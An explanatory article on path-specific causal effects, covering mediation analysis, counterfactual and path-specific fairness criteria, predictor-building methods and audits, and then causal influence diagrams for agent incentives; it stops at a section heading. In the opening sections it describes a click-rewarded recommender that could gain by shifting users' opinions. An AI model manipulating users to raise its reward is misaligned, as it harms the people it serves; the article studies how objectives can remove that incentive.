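# Path-specific causal effects in counterfactual fairness and in the design of agent incentives

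## What does it mean for a cause to act along one path?

A path-specific effect is the change a cause produces in an outcome through only some of the paths between them. The idea comes from causal inference, the branch of statistics that distinguishes causation from correlation. Medical researchers wanted it so they could measure how much of a drug's benefit comes from the drug itself and how much from other things patients do because they take it. Fairness researchers now use it to specify when it is acceptable for race or sex to influence a decision, and some AI safety researchers use the same mathematics to train systems that gain nothing by manipulating people.

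*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) describes two design problems where the causal path matters. In the first, a university uses a model to predict applicants' grades and decide whom to admit. It wants accurate predictions, but it does not want to treat applicants differently because of their race or gender. In the paper's hypothetical cohort, a student's race affects which high school they attended, the school affects the quality of their education, and their education affects their grades. A model that is not given an applicant's race can therefore still be influenced by it through the school. Hardly anyone would defend a model that lowered applicants' predicted grades because of race itself. Reasonable people could disagree about lowering them because of a weak school, since schooling does affect how students do at university.

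In the second problem, an algorithm recommends posts to a user and is rewarded for clicks. Posts get clicks because they suit the user's interests. They can also shift the user's opinions, and a user with more polarised opinions may click more predictably. The designers want posts to affect clicks through the user's interests but not through changes in the user's opinions. They cannot require that posts have no effect on clicks at all, because the recommender would then be useless.

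### Graphs, models and interventions

To separate the two routes, we draw a causal graph, a diagram without cycles in which an arrow from X to Y means that X directly influences Y. X is then a parent of Y. The recommender's graph needs three arrows, from posts to clicks, from posts to opinion, and from opinion to clicks. A path (strictly, a directed path) is a chain of arrows that all point the same way, so posts reach clicks by two paths, one direct and one through opinion. Whether an influence is direct depends on which variables the diagram includes. Adding a variable for the user's attention between posts and clicks would turn the direct arrow into a chain without changing anything about the user.

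A causal graph shows which variables influence which, but not by how much. A structural causal model adds this information by combining the graph with a function for each variable and a probability distribution over the unmodelled factors, which are the influences on the variables that the graph leaves out. Each function computes a variable's value from the values of its parents and its own unmodelled factor. All the randomness in the model comes from the unmodelled factors, so once they are fixed for a particular user, the functions determine everything else. The model therefore supports claims about what would have happened to that user as well as claims about averages.

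An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value by replacing the variable's function with a constant and leaving every other function unchanged. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference between setting a variable and observing it with a farmer's lawn sprinkler. The season influences both how long the sprinkler runs and how much it rains, and sprinkler and rain together make the pavement slippery. A farmer who finds that the sprinkler ran for ten minutes learns something about the season, and so about the rain, but learns nothing about either by turning it on for ten minutes by hand, because that cuts the arrow from season to sprinkler.

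A variable's potential response is the value it would take under an intervention. Let O(d) be the opinion a user would hold if the system showed posts d, and let U(d, o) be the number of clicks that would follow from posts d and opinion o. A nested counterfactual puts one potential response inside another. For example, U(political, O(apolitical)) is the number of clicks on political posts from a user whose opinions are those that apolitical posts would have produced. Nobody can observe this quantity, because the same user cannot see only political posts and also only apolitical ones. The model still defines its value, which we can calculate by finding the opinion under apolitical posts and using it with political posts as inputs to the clicks function. The difference between this value and U(apolitical, O(apolitical)) is the effect of political posts on clicks apart from any effect they have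 through opinions.

### A worked example

Take an invented version of the admissions case with four variables. A is the applicant's group, 0 or 1; D is the school, represented by a number; W is a test score; and Y is the predicted grade. The functions are

D = 2A,  W = A + D,  Y = A + 3D + 4W,

with every unmodelled factor at zero. (Other values would make no difference to what follows. An applicant who tests five points higher for reasons outside the model gets a prediction 20 points higher in either group, and the 20 drops out of any comparison between the groups.)

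Setting A to 0 makes every other variable 0. Setting A to 1 makes D equal 2, W equal 1 + 2 = 3, and Y equal 1 + 6 + 12 = 19. The group therefore changes the prediction by 19 in total, along four paths: directly, through the school alone, through the test alone, and through the school and then the test.

To split the 19 among the paths, we write the prediction out in full as Y(A, D(A), W(A, D(A))). The variable A appears four times, once at the start of each path. Setting one of these to 1 and the other three to 0 sends the change in A along a single path, while everything off that path behaves as if the applicant still belonged to group 0.

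| Path | Nested counterfactual | Predicted grade |
|---|---|---|
| A → Y | Y(1, D(0), W(0, D(0))) | 1 + 3×0 + 4×0 = 1 |
| A → D → Y | Y(0, D(1), W(0, D(0))) | 0 + 3×2 + 4×0 = 6 |
| A → W → Y | Y(0, D(0), W(1, D(0))) | 0 + 3×0 + 4×1 = 4 |
| A → D → W → Y | Y(0, D(0), W(0, D(1))) | 0 + 3×0 + 4×2 = 8 |

The prediction is 0 when all four places hold a 0, so each value in the table is also the size of the effect, and 1, 6, 4 and 8 add up to the 19. Because these functions only add and scale, multiplying the coefficients along each path gives the same effects: 2 × 3 = 6 for the school alone, 1 × 4 = 4 for the test alone, and 2 × 1 × 4 = 8 for the school and then the test.

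The nested counterfactual for A → D → W → Y contains the school twice, as D(0) = 0 where the school feeds the prediction and as D(1) = 2 where it feeds the test. No intervention on the school could produce this, because an intervention gives D one value, which every function that uses D then receives. The nested counterfactual instead changes the signal that travels along each arrow. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose definitions most of this literature uses, generalizes this point in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001), suggesting that choosing the inputs a mechanism receives is more fundamental to causation than fixing the values of variables.

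*Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (Chiappa and Gillam, 2018), following earlier work by Ilya Shpitser, gives a mechanical procedure for writing such expressions for any path or set of paths. The procedure starts at the outcome and takes each incoming arrow in turn. An arrow off the chosen paths gets the value it would carry had A stayed at its reference value. For an arrow on a chosen path, the procedure moves back to the variable the arrow comes from and repeats, until the chosen arrows lead back to A, which then takes its new value.

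The rule also applies to sets of paths. Suppose an admissions office accepts any influence that runs through the school. The two paths through D together give Y(0, D(1), W(0, D(1))) = 6 + 8 = 14. The office would object to the remaining 5, which comes from the group's direct influence and its influence through the test score apart from schooling. Another office, which considers unequal schools unjust, would object to all 19. Both offices use the same arithmetic, and the model does not determine which of them is right.

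### Where the definitions come from

The shortcut of multiplying along arrows is much older than nested counterfactuals. Statisticians call the subject mediation analysis, where a mediator is a variable on a path between a cause and an outcome. Daniel, De Stavola and colleagues (2015), in *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators*, trace it from Wright's path analysis of 1921 to the regression methods that Baron and Kenny set out for psychologists in 1986. The usual model was linear. In an example from Pearl (2014), in *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation*, an educational programme directly raises exam scores by β. It also raises homework by α, and each unit of homework adds γ to the score. The direct effect is β, the indirect effect is αγ, and the total is β + αγ.

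This works only if each influence has the same strength whatever the values of the other variables. If homework helps only students on the programme, there is no single γ to multiply by. In 1992 Robins and Greenland, writing in epidemiology, gave counterfactual definitions that do not need this assumption, and Pearl's 2001 paper linked such definitions to causal graphs.

Pearl defines three effects of a cause X on an outcome Y, where Z stands for the variables in between, called mediators. Each effect concerns a change in X from a reference value x₀ to a new value x₁. The total effect is the average, over the population, of Y(x₁) − Y(x₀), where the cause changes and everything downstream responds. The natural direct effect is the average of Y(x₁, Z(x₀)) − Y(x₀), where the cause changes but each person's mediators keep the values they would have had without the change. The natural indirect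 effect is the average of Y(x₀, Z(x₁)) − Y(x₀), where the cause stays at x₀ but the mediators take the values they would have had if it had changed. In the admissions example, with school and test both as mediators, the total effect is 19, the direct effect is 1 and the indirect effect is 18.

The natural direct effect differs from the controlled direct effect, which holds the mediator at one prescribed value for everybody. In Pearl's example, a drug causes headaches, and patients take aspirin for them, which may affect how well the drug works. Someone deciding whether doctors should encourage aspirin wants the controlled direct effect of the drug, both with aspirin at a given dose and without it. A manufacturer who hopes to stop the drug from causing headaches wants the natural direct effect, because people taking the improved drug would still use aspirin as they do now for their other headaches.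 The controlled effect has no indirect counterpart, because holding mediators constant blocks the indirect paths, while the direct arrow contains no variable that could be held constant to block it.

Pearl also takes the natural direct effect to be a direct translation of a test for discrimination that a US appeals court stated in 1996. The test is whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race and everything else had been the same. Let x₀ be male, x₁ female, Y hiring and Z qualifications. The natural direct effect is then the expected change in men's hiring if employers treated their applications as though women had sent them. The natural indirect effect is the expected change in men's hiring if men had the qualifications they would have had as women. In his 2014 review, Pearl wants both effects because they bear on different policies. Making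 hiring blind to gender and making education equal are separate and costly projects, and a policymaker would like to know beforehand which would do more to narrow the hiring gap.

Some questions fit neither definition. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, consider AZT, a harsh AIDS drug. In their model, AZT affects survival directly. It also causes pneumonia, which doctors treat with antibiotics, and headaches, which patients treat with painkillers. A researcher who suspects that antibiotics and AZT interact badly may want to know how AZT would affect survival if antibiotics acted on survival as they would have without AZT, and everything else went on as usual. That question leaves out one indirect path and keeps the others.

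Pearl's general definition of a path-specific effect handles such cases. It starts with a chosen set of arrows that make up the paths of interest. In each variable's function, every parent whose arrow was not chosen is fixed at the value it would have had under x₀. The path-specific effect is the total effect of X on Y in this altered model. For the path A → D → W → Y, the altered admissions model reads D = 2A, W = 0 + D, Y = 0 + 3×0 + 4W. Y therefore equals 8A, and moving A from 0 to 1 gives the 8 in the table. Choosing every arrow gives the total effect, choosing only A → Y gives the natural direct effect, and choosing all arrows except A → Y gives the natural indirect effect. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, restate this definition in their own notation and use it to build a training objective for AI systems. The definition specifies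 the effect for a given model but does not guarantee that it can be computed from data.

### Why the parts need not add up to the whole

Path-specific effects do not in general sum to the total effect, as they do in the admissions example, so they cannot always be treated as shares of it. Suppose that D = 2A still holds, but the test is removed and the prediction is Y = A × D. At A = 0, the prediction is 0 × 0 = 0. The natural direct effect changes the group to 1 and keeps the school at 0, which gives 1 × 0 = 0, so the effect is 0. The natural indirect effect keeps the group at 0 and changes the school to 2, which gives 0 × 2 = 0, so this effect is also 0. The total effect is 2, because changing both gives 1 × 2 = 2.

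The calculation is correct. The group matters only when the school differs from 0, and the school matters only when the group is 1, so changing either one alone has no effect. Pearl's aspirin story contains a patient of this kind, who takes aspirin if and only if treated and for whom the treatment works only with aspirin. If the patient's aspirin is kept at its untreated level of zero, the treatment does nothing. Giving aspirin without the treatment also does nothing if aspirin has no benefit of its own. Medical statisticians call the missing part of the effect a mediated interaction. *The mediating role of the venules between smoking and ischemic stroke* studies whether smoking causes strokes by widening the venules (very small veins). It separates out such a component, defined as the case where the mediator affects the outcome only when the exposure is present.

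The direct and indirect effects can also add up to more than the total effect. In *Path-Specific Effects*, a philosophical treatment of Pearl's definitions, Weinberger points to cases where either path would be enough to bring about the outcome. Suppose D equals A, and Y is 1 if either A or D is 1. The total, direct and indirect effects are each 1, so adding the direct and indirect effects counts the same outcome twice.

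Pearl found that the total effect of moving from x₀ to x₁ exactly equals the natural direct effect of that move minus the natural indirect effect of the reverse move, from x₁ back to x₀. In the example Y = A × D, when A = 1 the school is at 2 and the prediction is 2. If only the school reverts, the prediction falls to 1 × 0 = 0, so the indirect effect of the reverse move is −2. The direct effect of the forward move is 0, so the total effect is 0 − (−2) = 2. In a linear model, an effect and its reverse are equal in size and opposite in sign, so subtracting the reverse indirect effect is the same as adding the forward one. That is why the older literature could add direct and indirect effects.

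The number of ways to divide a total effect exactly among its paths grows quickly with the number of mediators. A appears in four places in the admissions prediction. If we change these from 0 to 1 one at a time, the four resulting changes in the prediction sum to the total effect, whatever the order. There are 24 possible orders, and Daniel and colleagues show that for two mediators these give the only exact divisions of a total effect into its path-specific parts. In the additive admissions model, all 24 give 1, 6, 4 and 8. When variables interact, different orders can give different divisions, and the choice among them is in many settings somewhat arbitrary. With three mediators, there are eight paths and 40,320 orders.

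Weinberger advises treating a path-specific effect as a description of how one path would transmit a particular change in the cause if the other paths did not transmit it, rather than as a contribution to a total effect. This definition remains meaningful when variables interact, but the result depends on which change is considered. Weinberger's running example is the birth-control pill, which raises the risk of thrombosis through a chemical in the blood and lowers it by preventing pregnancy, which is itself a cause of thrombosis. A woman who does not take the pill may ask how it would have affected her risk if it had not changed her chance of pregnancy. A woman who takes it may ask what her risk would have been without it if her chance of pregnancy had stayed as low as the pill made it. Both questions concern the direct path, but they can have different answers.

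The same dependence can mislead anyone who uses a path-specific effect as a test. Suppose an auditor checks the rule Y = A × D for direct influence of the group. If the auditor starts from group 0, where the school is 0, and changes only the group, the prediction stays at 0. If the auditor starts from group 1, where the school is 2, and changes only the group, the prediction drops from 2 to 0. Both results are correct, but an auditor who reported only the first would clear a rule that can give two applicants from the same school different predictions because of their group.

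## When is a decision counterfactually fair, and when do only some paths count?

In the invented example, one admissions office objected to all 19 points of the group's effect, and the other objected only to the 5 points that do not pass through the school. Researchers have turned both positions into formal criteria and built predictors meant to satisfy them.

### Counting every path

The stricter position is counterfactual fairness. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a decision about a person fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to a different demographic group. Let A be the sensitive attribute, X everything else on record about the person, and Ŷ the prediction. Let Ŷ(a) be the prediction that would result from setting A to a. The predictor is counterfactually fair if, for all values x, a, a′ and y,

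P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | X = x, A = a).

Both sides of the equation describe the same people, those whose actual attribute is a and actual record is x. The left side is the probability that they receive prediction y. The right side is the probability that they would have received y if their attribute had been a′ and everything it affects had changed accordingly. This differs from comparing two people with the same record but different attributes.

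The right side takes three steps to compute. Suppose that the test score in the admissions example also depends on an unmodelled factor e, so that W = A + D + e, and that an applicant from group 1 attended school 2 and scored 8. The first step is to compute e from the applicant's record, which gives e = 8 − 1 − 2 = 5. The second is to set A to 0. The third is to recompute the other variables with e still at 5, which gives D = 0, W = 5 and Y = 0 + 0 + 20 = 20. The actual prediction was 1 + 6 + 32 = 39, so this predictor is not counterfactually fair.

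Kusner and colleagues prove that a predictor is counterfactually fair if it uses only non-descendants of A, the variables that no directed path from A reaches. Changing A does not change these variables, so it cannot change a prediction computed from them. In the example, the only such variable is e. Nobody records e, but the office can calculate it from the score and the group, and the predictor 4e gives the applicant 20 points whichever group they belong to. An applicant from group 0 who also scored 8 has e = 8 and gets 32. A counterfactually fair predictor can therefore give different predictions to two people with the same score, and computing those predictions requires their groups.

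A model can be unfair even if it never sees the protected attribute, contrary to a common idea. In one of the paper's illustrations, aggressive drivers have more accidents and also like red cars. Members of one race like red cars too, but they drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer who prices by car colour alone therefore overcharges them. If the relationships are linear, an insurer who uses both colour and race prices by aggressiveness, which is counterfactually fair.

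The definition applies to individuals because opposite effects on different people can cancel out in an average. If a predictor strongly favoured half the population because of their attribute and strongly penalised the other half, the average effect could be zero.

Almost every variable in a typical file is a descendant of race or sex, so a designer who relies on the lemma alone has little to predict from. Using more of the information in the file requires further assumptions. One option is to postulate a hidden cause, such as a student's knowledge, and estimate it from the record. A stronger assumption is that every recorded variable is the sum of the attribute's contribution and an individual remainder, as in the example above. The designer then predicts from the remainders.

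Kusner and colleagues tested both methods on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 US law schools, predicting first-year grades from entrance exam scores and earlier grades. A model that used every variable, including race and sex, had a root-mean-square error (the typical size of its errors) of 0.873. Leaving out race and sex raised the error to 0.894. The error was 0.929 for the model that used only estimated knowledge and 0.918 for the model that used remainders, about 6 and 5 per cent higher than the full model's.

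They then checked whether the two ordinary models were counterfactually fair. Assuming the causal model with hidden knowledge was true, they simulated the same students with a different race or sex and compared the predictions. Changing race shifted both models' predictions, though less for the model that ignored race and sex. Changing sex made almost no difference, because sex had very little influence on grades and test scores in the fitted causal model. The check assumes that the causal model is right and cannot test it, and they describe such models as provisional conjectures.

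### Why others count only some paths

Counterfactual fairness gives an awkward answer for the Berkeley graduate admissions data. Of the 4,526 applicants, the university admitted 45.5% of the men and 30.4% of the women. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) recounts that the women had applied to more competitive departments and, after adjustment for department, did slightly better than the men. Sex influenced the choice of department, which influenced the chance of admission. A woman rejected by a competitive department might, as a man, have applied to an easier one and been admitted. In that case her rejection was counterfactually unfair, even if the department never considered her sex.

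Many people would not blame the admissions staff for that. Kilbertus and colleagues call department choice a resolving variable, because they accept the attribute's influence through it as non-discriminatory. A sceptic suspects every path from the attribute to the decision unless it passes through a resolving variable. Someone with what they call the benevolent viewpoint accepts every path unless it passes through a proxy, such as a name or the language spoken at home. The two disagree about any path that contains neither kind of variable, so a regulator has to decide whether to presume that such paths are discriminatory. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that, even after everyone has agreed on the resolving variables, no criterion computed from the data alone can determine in general whether a predictor discriminates in the sceptic's sense, because two different causal graphs can produce exactly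 the same data.

Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, define discrimination as an effect of the sensitive attribute along paths that someone has disallowed. In their example, an agency hires construction workers. Sex influences hiring directly, and also through the number of children an applicant has and through a test of physical strength. They disallow the direct path and the path through children, but allow the path through strength. Under path-specific counterfactual fairness, Chiappa and Gillam's corresponding criterion for individuals, the decision about a person should be the one they would have received had their attribute been different along the unfair paths only.

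Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *PC-Fairness*, put these criteria into one formula. Let π be the set of paths under scrutiny, s₀ and s₁ two values of the attribute, and o whatever we hold as known about the people concerned. The path-specific counterfactual effect is

P(Ŷ(s₁ along π, s₀ along all other paths) = y | o) − P(Ŷ(s₀) = y | o).

The predictor is fair if this difference is zero or, in a looser version, within a chosen tolerance. Different choices of π and o give the earlier criteria.

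| Criterion | Paths in π | What o contains |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect | All | Nothing, so the effect is an average over everybody |
| Direct discrimination | The arrow from attribute to decision | Nothing, or the attribute |
| Indirect discrimination | Paths through variables whose use has no legal justification | Nothing, or the attribute |
| Counterfactual fairness | All | The attribute and the whole record |
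| Individual direct discrimination | The arrow from attribute to decision | The attribute and the whole record |
| Individual indirect discrimination | Paths through variables whose use has no legal justification | The attribute and the whole record |

According to Wu and colleagues, nobody had studied the criterion in the last row before.

### Who decides which paths are unfair

As with the two admissions offices, the graph does not determine which paths belong in π, and the reasons for choosing them are moral or legal. Nabi and Shpitser call the choice a "domain specific issue". A fitness test is reasonable when hiring a builder but not an accountant, although the arrows from sex to fitness to hiring are the same in both cases. In *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* (2024), the list of impermissible paths likewise depends on ethical standards and context.

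Reasonable people can disagree about which paths in the same graph are fair. In the Berkeley case, the direct path from sex to admission is suspect. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) instead describes an admissions committee that wants to consider race directly, as affirmative action, but block its influence through culturally biased tests. Nabi and Shpitser propose a version of their method for that purpose, which sets a minimum for the effect along approved paths.

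The choice of which paths to allow can also be hard to see in a technical set-up. When Nabi and Shpitser predicted reoffending, they allowed the path from race through prior convictions, and said this was for illustration. Somebody who believes that the police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct would disallow it. Kusner and colleagues raise this worry about arrest records, which in their example reflect where a city sends its officers as well as who breaks the law. Counterfactual fairness is not neutral either, because it amounts to judging every path unfair. A designer must also decide which attributes are sensitive, and Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, insists that no automated procedure should make that decision.

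### Building the predictor by correcting variables

For the office that accepts any influence through the school, the method of Chiappa and Gillam changes the applicant's record before making the prediction. It works as follows for the applicant from group 1 with school 2 and score 8.

1. Infer the unmodelled factor from the record, as before: e = 8 − 1 − 2 = 5.
2. Recompute the test score with the group at its baseline of 0 on the unfair arrow from group to test, and leave the school alone: 0 + 2 + 5 = 7.
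3. Recompute the prediction from the corrected score, with the group at 0 on the direct arrow as well: 0 + 3×2 + 4×7 = 34.

The original prediction was 39, so the correction removed the 5 points that the office objected to. The applicant keeps the 14 points that came through the school and the 20 earned by testing five points higher than the model predicted. Any variable downstream of a corrected one also needs recomputing. For example, if the office had objected to the arrow from group to school, the test score would have needed recomputing from the corrected school.

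In realistic models the functions are not linear and the record does not determine the unmodelled factors exactly. Chiappa and Gillam therefore train a neural network to estimate a distribution over the factors for each person, draw many samples from it, run the corrected functions on each sample and average the predictions. If the fitted functions miss some of the attribute's influence, the estimated factors include it and bring it back into the corrected prediction. To prevent this, the training penalises any difference between groups in the distribution of the estimated factors.

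### Building the predictor by constraining the fit

Nabi and Shpitser leave the records alone and change the fitted model. They need the effect along the disallowed paths to be identifiable, that is, computable from data given the causal graph. They estimate it with a formula g and choose limits within which it must fall. They then look for the model parameters that make the observed data most probable, subject to

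lower limit ≤ g(data) ≤ upper limit.

The result describes a "fair world", as close as possible to the real one but with the disallowed effect removed or reduced. New applicants still come from the real world, and their records carry the unfair influence. So the method keeps only the parts of a record whose distribution is the same in both worlds, such as age, and averages over the rest. *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models* (2019) also treats prediction for new people as a key difficulty of this approach. In the admissions example, averaging would give every applicant in a group the same prediction, so the applicant who tested five points higher would gain no advantage.

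Nabi and Shpitser think some such loss is unavoidable, because they want to prevent the efficient use of unfair information. Chiappa and Gillam reply that only the unfair part of each variable has to be removed. They make a similar criticism of the linear procedure of Kilbertus and colleagues, which removes a proxy's influence on the prediction. If each unit of a proxy P raises a feature X by β, the procedure predicts from X − βP, so that the direct use of P cancels its influence through X. This also removes any legitimate information in the proxy.

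Researchers have applied both methods to one dataset, the Adult census records of 48,842 people, where the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year.

| Data | Paths removed | Method | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending scores, Florida | Race, direct | Nabi and Shpitser | 67.8% | 66.4% |
| Adult census | Sex, direct and through marital status | Nabi and Shpitser | 82% | 72% |
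| Adult census | Sex, direct and through marital status | Chiappa and Gillam | 82.9% | 80.2% |
| Berkeley, with added bias | Sex, direct | Chiappa and Gillam | 71.6% | 67.1% |
| German credit | Sex, direct and through savings, bank account status and housing | Chiappa and Gillam | 76.0% | 76.0% |

On the Adult data, the unconstrained model had a disallowed effect of 3.16 on the odds scale, where 1 means no effect. A woman's odds of a high predicted income would have been about three times as high if her sex and marital status had been those she would have had as a man. The constraint held the effect between 0.95 and 1.05 but lowered accuracy by ten percentage points. Chiappa and Gillam report that a dummy classifier, which ignores the individual, gets about 74% on these data, so the constrained model did no better than that. Their own model had an accuracy of 80.2% partway through training.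 With more training under the penalty, its accuracy fell to 79.4% and then to the dummy level, so the loss of accuracy depends partly on when the designer stops training.

These accuracies compare predictions with historical outcomes, which may contain the unfairness the method is meant to remove, so a lower score is not always a worse result. The Berkeley test avoids this problem because Chiappa and Gillam added the bias themselves. They altered the data to favour men and found that department alone predicted the altered decisions with 67.9% accuracy. A perfect correction would score about the same, and theirs scored 67.1%.

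A constraint can also appear to work when it has failed. Nabi and Shpitser simulated data with a true direct effect of about 3, fitted an outcome model of the wrong form, and constrained the effect to lie between -0.5 and 0.5. The constraint held when they estimated the effect with a formula that relied on the wrong model, but a formula designed to tolerate that kind of error gave a remaining effect of 3.07. They recommend using formulas that do not depend on the outcome model, because designers usually choose that model for its predictive accuracy rather than for being correct.

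### Checking an existing system

An auditor can test someone else's classifier by changing the entry for race or sex, leaving the rest of the record alone, and checking whether the answer changes. This swap measures only the direct path from the attribute to the decision. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), a survey of fairness methods, describes counterfactual fairness in roughly these terms, with all other attributes held constant. It also describes an "Unfairness Score", the share of people whose predicted label changes under such a swap. A lender that never looks at sex but relies on incomes that sex has influenced would pass this test, even though counterfactual fairness was designed for that case.

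Ceragioli and Primiero (2025), in *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)*, make the same point and offer a formal procedure that respects the causal graph. In one example, a classifier gives a married man with a doctorate, five years' experience and an income of 65,000 a 60% chance of a loan. To test how it would treat him if he were divorced, the auditor changes his marital status and deletes his income and experience, because marital status influences both in the graph. If the classifier still gives 60% based on the remaining variables, it passes for this man. The proof system's rules check that the second record is the counterfactual version of the first.

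The procedure needs no equations for how marital status affects income, so auditors can use it on a system whose inner workings are hidden. But it leaves the man's income blank instead of filling in the income he would have had. A classifier might lower his chances simply because it has less information, and an auditor could mistake that for unfairness.

Both kinds of test need data on the sensitive attribute, which the law often makes unavailable. Wang and colleagues point out that European data protection law restricts the collection of data on ethnic origin, and that US regulators expect lenders to be fair without collecting data on race or sex. A lender without this data cannot calculate the remainders that a counterfactually fair predictor uses.

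### Is it only demographic parity?

Demographic parity requires predictions to have the same distribution in every group. For example, a college would admit the same share of each group. Checking this doesn't require a causal model. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that the causal modeling in counterfactual fairness adds very little to demographic parity.

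In the simplest setting, a counterfactually fair predictor depends only on unmodelled factors, so if these factors are independent of the group, the predictions are too. Silva, who co-wrote the original paper on counterfactual fairness, accepts this half of the argument for the basic criterion when nothing else links the group to the inputs.

The dispute is about whether demographic parity implies counterfactual fairness. Rosenblatt and Witter take any predictor that satisfies demographic parity and define its output as the unmodelled factor. A prediction that repeats this factor does not change when the group changes, so it is counterfactually fair. They acknowledge that the proof lets them choose the causal model. Silva objects that this treats a mathematical construction as a real cause. Counterfactual fairness concerns what would have happened to actual people, and defining a variable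 cannot establish that.

A counterexample from Silva shows that a predictor can satisfy demographic parity without being counterfactually fair. The predictor scores applicants by how many standard deviations they are above or below their own group's average. If test scores are normally distributed, the predictions have the same distribution in both groups, so demographic parity holds. But where an applicant two standard deviations above average would have stood in the other group depends on the correlation between the score a person has in one group and the score they would have had in the other. If the correlation is 1, the applicant would still have been two above, and the predictor is counterfactually fair. If it is 0.5, they would on average have been only one above, and the predictor is not counterfactually fair. Nobody can observe both scores for one person, so the correlation can't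 be determined from data or experiments.

The model with individual remainders that Kusner and colleagues used on the law school data implicitly sets this correlation to 1. Rosenblatt and Witter's practical point is fair for designers who adopt such a model without independent evidence, since rescaling scores within each group would achieve much the same thing. They also report that two simple rescaling methods beat three existing algorithms on fairness, accuracy and speed. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because one of the three algorithms just left out race and sex, and the original paper had used it as an unfair baseline.

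Path-specific criteria differ even more clearly from demographic parity. According to Chiappa and Gillam, sex influenced admission only through department in the unaltered Berkeley data. If that path is considered fair, the admissions satisfy a path-specific criterion, even though the university admitted men at one and a half times the rate of women.

### Would everyone reject the resulting policies?

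Nilforoshan and colleagues study what happens when an institution adopts these criteria as rules for its decisions. In their example, a college has a fixed number of places and sees each applicant's race and test score. They consider people who all want more graduates but differ in how much they also value admitting members of a disadvantaged group. A policy is strongly Pareto dominated if all of these people prefer some other policy with the same number of places. They prove that for almost every distribution of applicants, any policy that satisfies counterfactual or path-specific fairness is strongly Pareto dominated. In their simulation of 100,000 applicants, an alternative policy produced both more graduates and a more diverse class.

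Under some conditions, the only fair policy is a lottery that gives every applicant the same chance. Suppose the applicant with the best chance of admission has a 70% chance. Fairness requires this to equal the average chance of all the applicants this person might have been in the other group. If they could have had any score there, the average covers everybody in that group. Nobody's chance exceeds 70%, so the average can be 70% only if everybody in that group has exactly a 70% chance. The same reasoning in reverse gives 70% to everyone in the first group, whatever their scores. If the record also included age, and race did not influence it, the college could distinguish applicants by age, but still not by anything else.

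Whether the college must use a lottery depends on the same unobservable correlation as the dispute over demographic parity. If a change of group would have shifted every applicant's score by the same number of points, the college could admit by score, with cut-offs for the two groups that many points apart. Nilforoshan and colleagues state this exception, which covers the admissions example in this section, where the shift is 3 points, and the law school model with remainders. Their broader theorem also excludes such cases, since it assumes that a person's score in one group does not fix what it would have been in the other. They expect exact shifts to be rare, which is plausible because losing a good school probably lowers some children's scores much more than others'. Criteria that take less of the record into account also avoid the lottery, but the resulting policies are usually still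 dominated.

One reply is that the criteria apply to predictions rather than decisions. Silva, arguing against other critics, separates the prediction of an applicant's grades from the decision to admit, which can pursue further aims such as a minimum intake from poorer families. Nilforoshan and colleagues chose to study decisions and noted that the literature often blurs the two. The distinction helps only in part, because a college that ranked applicants by a counterfactually fair prediction could restore diversity with a minimum intake but would still ignore some information about who is likely to graduate.

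Another reply is that "every stakeholder" in the theorem means only those who judge a policy by its graduates and its diversity. Some people think an applicant has a claim not to lose a place because of the effects of race, even if honouring that claim means fewer graduates and less diversity. The theorem doesn't cover them, so they need not reject a policy that meets the criteria. Meeting the criteria still reduces both totals under the theorem, so defenders of the criteria need to argue that the loss is justified.

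The number of graduates is a doubtful measure if graduation depends on the same disadvantages as the test scores. Kusner and colleagues designed their criterion for such outcomes. Silva nevertheless concedes that a fair prediction does not make life easier for students once they arrive. A student who would have thrived in a fairer world may still fail, losing time and going into debt. Silva suggests remedies outside the predictor. Public or charitable funds could share the risk of a loan, and struggling students could transfer quickly to another programme.

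## How can a diagram show what an objective gives a system reason to do?

The fairness criteria apply to an existing predictor. Before training one, designers can ask whether the system's inputs and objective will favour an unfair predictor over a fair one. If every top-scoring predictor is unfair, better training will not help, and the designers have to change the inputs or the objective. Everitt and colleagues answer such questions from a causal graph. Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, calls their analysis descriptive because it finds the incentives a system already has, whereas Su designs contracts that add new ones.

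### Decisions and rewards in a causal graph

A causal influence diagram is a causal graph with three kinds of node. Decision nodes stand for what the system chooses, utility nodes for what it is trained to maximise, and structure nodes for everything else. No arrows leave a utility node. An arrow from a variable to a decision node means that the system observes the variable before it decides. Decision analysts developed influence diagrams to help people choose well, and Everitt and colleagues use them to predict what a trained system will do.

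Their grade predictor sees an applicant's high school and gender. Its diagram has these arrows:

- race → high school → education → grade → accuracy
- high school → predicted grade ← gender
- predicted grade → accuracy

Predicted grade is the decision and accuracy is the utility. In this hypothetical cohort, gender affects nothing except the prediction.

A structural causal influence model is a structural causal model that has such a diagram as its graph and no function yet for the decision. The missing function is called a policy. It maps what the system observes to a decision, and it may randomise. Once we choose a policy, we have an ordinary structural causal model, so interventions and nested counterfactuals work as before. An optimal policy maximises expected utility. The theorems below cover models with a single decision, which is enough for a predictor.

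The arrows have to be causal. Suppose a decision D sets a variable X to the same value, and X determines the utility. If we draw the last arrow from D instead of X, the diagram still fits the probabilities under every policy, but it no longer shows that the system gains its utility through X. Everitt and colleagues use a similar pair of diagrams to show why a purely statistical diagram is not enough.

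### Which observations are worth using

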